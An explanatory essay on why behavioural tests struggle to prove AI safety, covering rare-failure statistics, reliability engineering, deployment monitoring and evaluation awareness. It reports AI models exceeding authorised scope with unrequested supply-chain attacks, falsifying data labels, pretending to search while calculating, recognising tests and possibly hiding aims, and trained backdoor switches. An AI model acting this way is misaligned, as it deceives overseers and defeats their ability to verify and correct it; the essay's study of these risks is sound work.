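With a theory that weight matters, researchers know to recruit patients of different weights, and doctors can predict how the drug will affect future patients of similar weight.

Deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, provides no such list of things that matter. Training lets a model exploit any correlation that improves its performance. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy on six requests and finds that it refuses all the dangerous ones and grants all the safe ones. But the word "help" appears in every dangerous request and in none of the safe ones, so the toy may be reacting only to that word. If so, a child who asks it to "provide instructions for building a bomb" would get them.

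They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave. They would therefore require a human operator to oversee and answer for every high-risk use, such as medical devices or border control, whatever the system's scores. For uses where society can accept the risk, such as games and spam filters, they propose warning labels like those on cigarettes.

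The toy example shows how a small test can mislead, but a regulator who suspects that the toy model is reacting to "help" can check by rewording the requests, without any theory of neural networks. Coming up with that suspicion is harder, because the model could be using any of thousands of shortcuts. Someone testing cars has fewer possibilities to consider because physics rules some out, though not as many as the example implies. A badly set sensor could fire an airbag at 50 km/h and fail to fire it at 30, and no one could predict this from Newton's law. Engineers would have to examine the sensor or crash another car.

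Some good predictions also need no causal theory. A pollster who samples voters at random can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote as they do. Similarly, if testers draw a random sample of the requests that children actually make, the toy's error rate on that sample is a fair estimate of its error rate next week, as long as neither the toy nor the requests change. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers keep modifying their models until they pass, so a pass may reflect quirks of the benchmark. This is a good objection to tests that developers reuse, but it doesn't apply to a fresh sample that played no part in development.

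Their argument is strongest when conditions change. This year's requests may be a poor guide to next year's, and no random sample represents an attacker who searches for the one wording that works. Esposito and Zhang point out that a system could win regulators' approval with a high score on a worn-out benchmark and still carry risks that the score doesn't reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts to inform governments, makes a more moderate claim than Stanovsky and colleagues. It warns that test results from before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use or what risks it will pose. An overseer can accept this and give test results less weight without treating them as worthless.

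### How far follow-up can replace a theory

Stanovsky and colleagues admit that drugs have side effects nobody can explain. But they argue that when a drug or a car causes harm, scientists can correct the causal theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. Defenders of the standard view can reply that drug regulators also rely on trials, monitoring and recalls, which can work without a causal theory.

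The history of thalidomide supports this reply. Companies sold the drug for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. Stanovsky and colleagues cite the case to show the danger of discovering harm only after it has happened. But by their account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by requiring more rigorous trials, stricter safety tests, and proof that a drug was safe and effective. They do not list any requirement to explain how a drug works.

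Even rigorous trials miss many safety problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research finding that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Drugs that went through accelerated approval were 3.5 times as likely to receive one. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs and found that 36 later had some safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additional warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Withdrawals are also uncommon in Canada, where *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 among the 528 new substances approved between 1990 and 2009, or 4.2%.

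Follow-up catches problems that trials miss, and a better warning is often enough to deal with them. But regulators learned of these problems only after patients had been taking the drugs, in many cases for years.

Unlike drug manufacturers, AI companies that run a model on their own servers can monitor its use as it happens and switch it off for everyone at once. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers. A leading model may also have a successor within a year, before anyone discovers a problem that takes two years to emerge. And if the harm is an epidemic, discovering it afterwards is little use. The gradual release that Shevlane and colleagues propose helps only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

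*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study with funding from Microsoft, argues that after-the-fact supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. An agent chooses its own means to the user's goal and can recruit other agents, so its behaviour may drift as it works. Knowledge of the risks is also split between companies. A bank that uses a model may not know its weaknesses, and the developer who knows them doesn't know how the bank will use it. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, at least knows what is in the pill and what condition it is supposed to treat.

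### Release decisions in 2026

The lack of a causal theory is a serious problem for an overseer trying to conclude that a system is safe, but it matters much less once tests have shown that the system is dangerous. OpenAI made two important decisions on evidence of danger in September 2026. On 1 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra precautions. According to Axios, OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking capabilities.

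Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

AISI's tests of Astra produced similar evidence. TNW reports that AISI ran a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for hacking turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services the victim relies on). Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

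These findings were all presence claims about conduct, and none required anyone to decide whether Astra understands hacking. But OpenAI also released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. That decision relied on an absence claim, that users would not find a way around the refusals, and the objection from Stanovsky and colleagues applies fully to that claim.

OpenAI had reason to hold back GPT-6.1 whatever caused it to exceed its authority, but the engineers who have to repair it may need to know the cause. If the model misidentified the limits of its authority, clearer limits might help. If it identified them correctly and exceeded them anyway, clearer limits would probably achieve little.

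### Where comprehension might still matter

Evidence of understanding could help an overseer predict what a system will do in unfamiliar situations. If the toy understands why it should not help a child build a bomb, the overseer can expect it to refuse however the child words the request. But the overseer would need evidence of this understanding beyond the toy's refusals in the test. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A model that understands computer security well can use that knowledge to attack a network as well as defend one.

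Preventing harm sometimes requires a person to understand why a system's predictions are accurate. London discusses a neural network that estimated how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It correctly ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. Further tests against the same records would only have confirmed that the predictions were accurate. Somebody had to know why they were accurate, but a doctor could know this even if the network understood nothing.

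*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of explanation in medicine, argues more broadly for human understanding. It warns that a black-box algorithm can fail badly when hospitals use it on a new population, and that nobody may notice until patients come to harm. Staff at the Thai hospital could at least see that the model had not graded the images.

Understanding also seems relevant when an overseer relies on a model's explanation of its own behaviour. Reed and colleagues note that a language model, when asked, will give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. An overseer who accepts this account assumes that the model has some insight into why it acted. Even genuine explanations can have drawbacks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct a model's major errors when the model is explainable, possibly because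 they become overconfident.

An overseer can treat the explanation as another piece of behaviour and test it. Suppose the chemistry model's output attributes a refusal to the user naming a poison. The testers can remove the name and change nothing else. If the model still refuses, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it answers, the explanation has passed one test, and the testers have learned something useful without deciding whether the model understands itself.

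The case for requiring understanding is strongest when people delegate judgement to a machine. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers AI tools that inform decisions about when to stop treating a patient. Families and doctors often come into conflict over these decisions because it is unclear whether the main reason for stopping is, for example, that treatment is hopeless or that resources are short. An opaque tool could make such conflicts worse even if its predictions are more accurate than a doctor's. The family can reasonably ask for a reason that applies to their relative, and a good test record doesn't provide one. A doctor who makes the decision herself can still give that reason and take responsibility for it. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against autonomous black boxes in medicine compelling, but complain that many critics treat any use of an unexplained tool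 as letting the tool decide.

People often let AI agents make decisions. Suppose a hospital instructs an agent to shorten its waiting list. An employee would realise that the purpose is to treat patients sooner, and that deleting names from the list would not achieve this. The hospital can't write a test for every way of misreading the instruction, so it would like some assurance that the agent understands the purpose. On an ability-based account of understanding, that assurance would be evidence that the agent behaves dependably across a range of cases too wide to list. Someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious experience would want evidence of that too, but it would not obviously help the hospital predict whether the agent will delete names.

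Until the hospital has that assurance, it can let the agent propose changes but allow only staff to remove a name. This protects patients only if staff check each proposal, and Reed et al. and Stanovsky et al. both warn that people in this position may end up approving whatever the machine suggests.

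## How much can a clean test record prove?

Suppose the hospital's staff check 1,000 of the agent's proposals and find no errors. They may be tempted to let the agent remove names by itself. A calculation shows how often the agent could still make a mistake.

Let p be the agent's failure rate, meaning the probability that any one proposal is wrong. If the proposals are independent of one another, the probability that n of them in a row are right is

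(1 − p)ⁿ

This probability shrinks as p grows, so a long clean record counts against high values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent proposals, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 clean proposals the bound is 0.3%, so the record is compatible with 3,000 mistakes in a million uses. The agent may be much better than that, or even perfect, but 1,000 proposals are too few to show it.

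| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | about 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The chemistry laboratory's two hundred refusals belong in the top row. Lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many clean trials, and a single failure in n trials raises it to about 4.7/n.

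Whether a bound is low enough depends on how bad a failure would be and how many people use the system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It will produce one harmful output a day on average, and a tester would need three million clean trials to show that its failure rate is no higher than one in a million.

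### Two assumptions behind the rule

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test cases are a fair sample of real use. Tests of language models often break both assumptions.

Suppose a tester's 1,000 requests are really 40 requests, each reworded 25 times. If the model always treats the 25 versions alike, the tester has run only 40 trials, and the bound is about 7% instead of 0.3%. If the versions are merely similar, survey statisticians have a rough correction for the effective number of trials:

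effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). With m = 25 and r = 0.2, the 1,000 requests give as much information as about 172 independent ones, and the bound is 1.7%.

Failures in real use are not independent either. Once somebody publishes a wording that gets past a model's refusals, thousands of people can copy it. A model might go for months without a failure and then fail hundreds of times in an afternoon.

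Small differences in wording also make it hard to collect a fair sample. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested, and estimated how often each version would draw a harmful answer. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, about once in eight million attempts. The most effective rewording drew one 28% of the time. That is the worst of 25 versions, so the typical shift is smaller. But a tester who had tried only the original wording would have recorded a clean result, even though ordinary users might well phrase the request the other way.

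Real use also changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT conversations across several OpenAI releases. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Even perfectly chosen test cases will also give misleading results if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

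Testers often break the second assumption in a more useful way, by deliberately choosing difficult cases. A clean record on requests harder than real ones is stronger evidence than the rule of three suggests, provided that the test requests are hard in the same ways as the requests that cause failures in use.

### What engineers found with aircraft and cars

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with life-critical aircraft software, which is often required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

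Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy of a system that only just met this requirement would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

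They also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs that programmers had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six recorded stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. An AI developer who patches each successful attack as it appears faces a similar difficulty, because the rarer the remaining failures are, the longer it takes to find the next one.

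Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models have some of this advantage, since a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once and send them requests far faster than any one user would. But a person or another model still has to decide whether each answer is acceptable, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answers can take much longer than running the program.

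Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by treating reliability as a matter of rational belief. Suppose an observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then watches a program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

If a program has run for a year without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has only an even chance of surviving the next year. An observer with other grounds for trusting the program can be more confident, but has to defend those grounds separately. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

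Self-driving cars have a far less demanding target, and testing still takes too long. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), noted that American road accidents caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a company would need them to cover

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years, and the company would surely change its software in that time.

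Engineers still use testing despite these limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for the most critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Engineers therefore add evidence about how they built the system. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. They say this is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start, with few interacting parts. For cars, Kalra and Paddock suggested simulation, tests of selected dangerous situations and limited pilot schemes. Engineers can combine such evidence with the test results in a safety case,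 a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Much of this is hard to transfer to a language model. Nobody has written a precise specification of "gives no useful help to a poisoner", so there is no exact claim to prove, and a model consists of billions of interacting numbers rather than a few simple parts. But the hospital could verify the ordinary software around its agent. For example, it could prove that no deletion takes effect until a member of staff confirms it, and this guarantee would hold whatever the agent did.

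Developers also combine several safeguards, as aircraft designers do with spare components. If a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli considered this reasoning for programs written by separate teams and concluded that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The assumption looks even weaker for a chatbot, because an attacker searches for wording that defeats both safeguards.

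### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

AI researchers have tried to get more information from each test than "passed" or "failed". In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the randomness in a model's answers. A model that refuses a request today may answer it on the five-thousandth attempt, so each request has a probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if no tester has yet seen it. They call this the elicitation probability.

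Their method forecasts the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request in a much larger collection than the one tested. They convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let ψₙ be the score that only one request in n exceeds. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

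log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

For example, suppose the chemistry laboratory tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest one in 100 have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a usable procedure, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between one in 100 and one in 1,000. If the trend continues, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold step, to about 2.7 at one in 10,000 and 1.8 at one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time. An attacker who found that request and repeated it a few hundred times would probably get the procedure.

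Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

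Most of these experiments measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, because calculating it took little computation, but a model can give the same help in many other words. The forecasts also rely on future requests coming from the same source as the test requests. The laboratory can use them to predict how well a known kind of attack will work on a larger scale, but not how well an attack that nobody has invented yet will work.

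Angell and colleagues removed the need to pick one sentence. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, their estimate of the original model's risk is

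average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer therefore counts as only 1/200. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. But the tester needs access to the model's internal numbers, and outside auditors of commercial models rarely have it.

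Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of three increasingly strict thresholds, the probability of passing all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

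Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 prompts for an estimate. In these two models they looked for excessively long output, which wastes money but is much less serious than help with a weapon. A computer also assembles the prompts from random numbers, so they don't resemble what people type. They therefore warn that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a failure will happen in use.

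Williams and colleagues at OpenAI start from real use instead. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer, and have the unreleased model write a new one. They then compare how often it misbehaves in this simulation with how often it misbehaves after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that have caused trouble before and cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. The median forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

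The results in the full paper are less favourable. Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to testing whether the simulation would predict rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were not better overall, though they usually were where rates had changed substantially. OpenAI's summary gives the comparison only for those cases. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause.

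The simulation method improves testing for common misbehaviour because its test cases largely resemble real use. It helps much less with rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handled a billion conversations daily.

### When testers fail to find an ability

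A low failure rate alone doesn't show that a model is unable to do something. If the laboratory's chemists try for a week to get a usable procedure out of their model and fail, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but also that the chemists went about it badly.

Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it. If it has the ability, their methods would reveal it 60% of the time. After a failed attempt, the probability that the ability is there has fallen from 50% only to

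(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the methods would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the same failure to find it would leave about a 5% chance that the model has it. Repeating the weaker method may not help, because whatever made it fail the first time may make it fail again. The chemists can estimate how good their methods are by having a colleague train a harmless ability into a model and conceal it, then seeing whether they find it.

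Angell and colleagues show how much more a persistent tester can find. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any tricks, and only 1.6% drew a harmful answer when they took the model's single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on single answers but did worse after 10,000.

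An automated judge marked these answers, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But when the researchers tested Olmo-3-7B in the same way, the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests. Unless it made many more mistakes with Llama, most of the increase to 74% was genuine.

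Repetition is the crudest form of elicitation. Testers can also retrain the model, give it better tools, or change its harness. A change of harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A claim of absence should therefore state who tried, for how long, with what tools, and whether they retrained the model, so that an overseer can compare the attempt with what an attacker might do. An attacker can make ten thousand attempts by leaving a short program running overnight.

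### Evidence from ordinary use

After release, the public uses a system more often than any laboratory could test it, and under real conditions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that overseers need evidence from this use because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. A model may also answer the same input differently each time. Monitoring can confirm that a system works as expected, detect unforeseen outputs, and reveal the consequences of using the system in a new setting.

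The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with federal agencies and outside experts. It divides monitoring into six kinds, according to whether it checks that a system:

- still does its job;
- runs without interruption;
- works well for the people using it;
- resists attack and misuse;
- complies with the law;
- benefits society at large.

For the hospital's agent, a rise in wrongly deleted names would be an example of the first, and staff approving every proposal without reading it would be an example of the third.

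Practitioners at the workshops complained that they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and one participant observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Companies also see only part of what happens. Privacy law may prevent a customer from sharing its records with the developer, and employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

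These gaps matter because silence is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Suppose that monitoring detects a fraction d of all failures, each independently of the others. The rule of three then becomes

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If monitoring would catch every failure, a million uses without a reported failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million. If monitoring would catch only one failure in a hundred, the same record is equivalent to 10,000 fully monitored trials, and the bound rises to 300 in a million.

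For the hospital, d could be very low, because a patient whose name the agent has wrongly deleted hears nothing, just like a patient who is still waiting. Staff can avoid this problem by rechecking a random sample of deletions instead of waiting for complaints. If they recheck 3,000 and find no mistakes, the bound is 0.1%, and it applies to the hospital's own patients, at least until the developer updates the model.

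## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions tests but broke the legal limits on the road. In a laboratory test, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers and nobody turns the steering wheel. When Volkswagen's engine software detected signs like these, it ran the pollution controls fully, and at other times it cut them back. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

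The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, but it was wrong to infer that the cars would be just as clean on the road. A thousand more tests would have lowered the rule-of-three bound only for failures in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

A language model might behave differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it. This ability need not involve consciousness, which Volkswagen's software didn't have. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the change in behaviour deliberately, but a model could learn it in training without anybody intending it.

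### Two models with the same test results

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the problem as a theorem. He treats a model's alignment as a hidden property that governs how it behaves in every situation, including those nobody tests.

Let E be an evaluation, and let H_E be the finite set of exchanges between tester and model that can occur in it. Let θ be one hypothesis about the model's alignment. Each hypothesis fixes

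π_θ(a | h, z)

which is the probability that the model takes action a, given the exchange so far (h) and any clue in the context about whether this is a test (z). For the car, h would be the driving so far and z would be the motionless steering wheel. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a clue that carries any information at all about whether it is in a test. The clue doesn't have to be reliable.

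The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester sees only exchanges in H_E.
2. Some of the possible models can respond to z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give identical behaviour throughout H_E and different behaviour outside it.

It follows that for every possible set of test results D,

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

so no way of marking the results can tell the two apart. The proof is short. The probability of a whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of everything the tester sends and everything the model does in reply. The tester follows the same procedure in both cases, and by the third assumption the model's actions have the same probabilities, so the products are equal.

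The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because if two models behave identically in every test, the tests can't distinguish them. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, and the theorem would also hold for the talking toy that reacted only to the word "help" and could not recognise a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it undermines the usual remedy, testing on a fresh random sample of real requests. If the toy could also recognise the laboratory, it might answer the same requests differently there, and the sample would no longer be a reliable guide to its behaviour at home.

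Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The second agent's test record gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate, more than 3,000 times lower than 48.4%. But a tester who had removed the guardrails from even a few layouts would almost certainly have seen it fail.

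He also gave a language model a switch of this kind. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its standing instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they announced real use. It chose the correct label every time on new requests, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when he reworded the announcements. In most of the failures it produced neither label, and it gave the real-use label correctly only once. The model had learned to react to particular sentences and could not recognise tests in general.

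Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of this training as evidence that ordinary training does not reliably exclude such switches. That is reasonable, but he trained this switch in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would arise by accident. He calls behavioural evaluation indispensable and doesn't claim that models which pass tests are deceptive. He concludes that passing a test shows that a model belongs to the class of models that would pass it, some of which may behave badly elsewhere.

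### How far behaviour could differ outside the test

The theorem sets no limit on how differently two such models might behave in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit from the clues available to the model. He calls these clues "regime leakage", where the regime is either evaluation or deployment. His bound is

Δ ≤ B × √(2 × I(Z; R))

Here Δ is the difference between a model's average harm in tests and in real use, and B is the most harm a single action can do. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between the context Z and the regime R (testing or real use), which measures how much the context reveals about the regime. If the context reveals nothing, I(Z; R) is zero and so is Δ. The bound holds because the regime can influence the model only through the context, so the model's actions can't depend on the regime more than the context does. The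 bound also requires that the same action count as equally harmful in both regimes. Deleting a simulated file harms nobody, so a tester has to score it as if the file were real.

A simpler version shows how demanding this is. Suppose that tests and real uses are equally common, and that the best possible guesser, looking only at the context, could tell which was which a fraction g of the time. The model's failure rate in use can then differ from its failure rate in tests by at most

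2g − 1

If g is 60%, a model that never fails in tests could still fail in 20% of real uses. To guarantee that the failure rates in tests and real use differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, g would have to be 50.05% or lower, which means tests would have to be almost indistinguishable from real use.

These are worst cases, because they assume that a model picks up every clue and uses it to behave as badly as possible. They also count harmless differences as leakage. For example, testers ask about poisons far more often than the public does, so almost any safety test reveals something about the regime. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that nobody can generally calculate I(Z; R) for long exchanges. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to make tests resemble real use than as a figure for a safety report.

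He also tried training models to ignore the clues. He took two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, and trained them to misbehave on a cue. They would agree with a false claim when the prompt supplied a flat-earther's persona, write insecure code when it gave a particular year, or reveal a memorised secret in a "debug mode". He then penalised internal signs of the cue during training. At some strength of penalty, this suppressed the bad behaviour in five of the six combinations of model and failure, but it had no effect on the Qwen model's insecure code. In the Llama model, all three failures disappeared at some strengths and came back at higher ones, so a developer could not rely on increasing the penalty. He checked each failure with a single fixed prompt, so even the successes are tentative.

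### What a clean record is worth

An overseer needs to know how likely the bad cases are, as well as whether they are possible. Suppose that she thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, which it would pursue outside tests. The model then passes every test. To keep the calculation simple, assume that a model without such an aim would certainly have passed. If c is the probability that a model with a hidden aim would also look clean, Bayes' theorem gives

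P(hidden aim | clean record) = 0.05c / (0.05c + 0.95)

If concealment always succeeds, c is 1 and the probability stays at 5%, so she has learned nothing from the tests. If a concealing model would look clean only 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. A clean record is therefore some evidence against hidden aims unless concealment always succeeds.

She has to estimate c, though, and running more tests may not reduce it much. Suppose that half of the models with hidden aims would recognise every test and behave well, while the other half would never recognise one and would give themselves away in 40% of tests. After n tests,

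c = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ

The probability of a hidden aim falls from 5% to 4% after one test and to 2.6% after ten. Further tests don't lower it, because the concealing models that remain recognise every test. If she made the tests realistic enough that only one in ten concealing models recognised them, running enough of them could bring the probability down to about 0.5%.

### How often models notice

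The most common way to measure evaluation awareness is to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and count how often it mentions that this might be a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness "significantly" more than earlier models.

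OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, reports figures from two kinds of test. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI agents. Apollo placed Astra in six environments that offered opportunities for deception or sabotage.

| Model | Setting | Cases with stated awareness |
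|---|---|---|
| Several models | Original staff tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated staff tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated staff tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

The type of test affects these rates at least as much as the choice of model. The first row also shows that models occasionally suspect a test while doing real work.

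Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. In the Bayesian calculation, this means that c could be close to 1.

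A count of remarks about testing is itself a behavioural proxy, and it may miss much of a model's awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that developers underestimate evaluation awareness and that reading the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. This is a particular concern with Astra, which OpenAI found less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Transformer, an AI publication, points out that Astra voiced more awareness than Sol even though it writes out less of its reasoning. The real increase may therefore be larger than the table shows.

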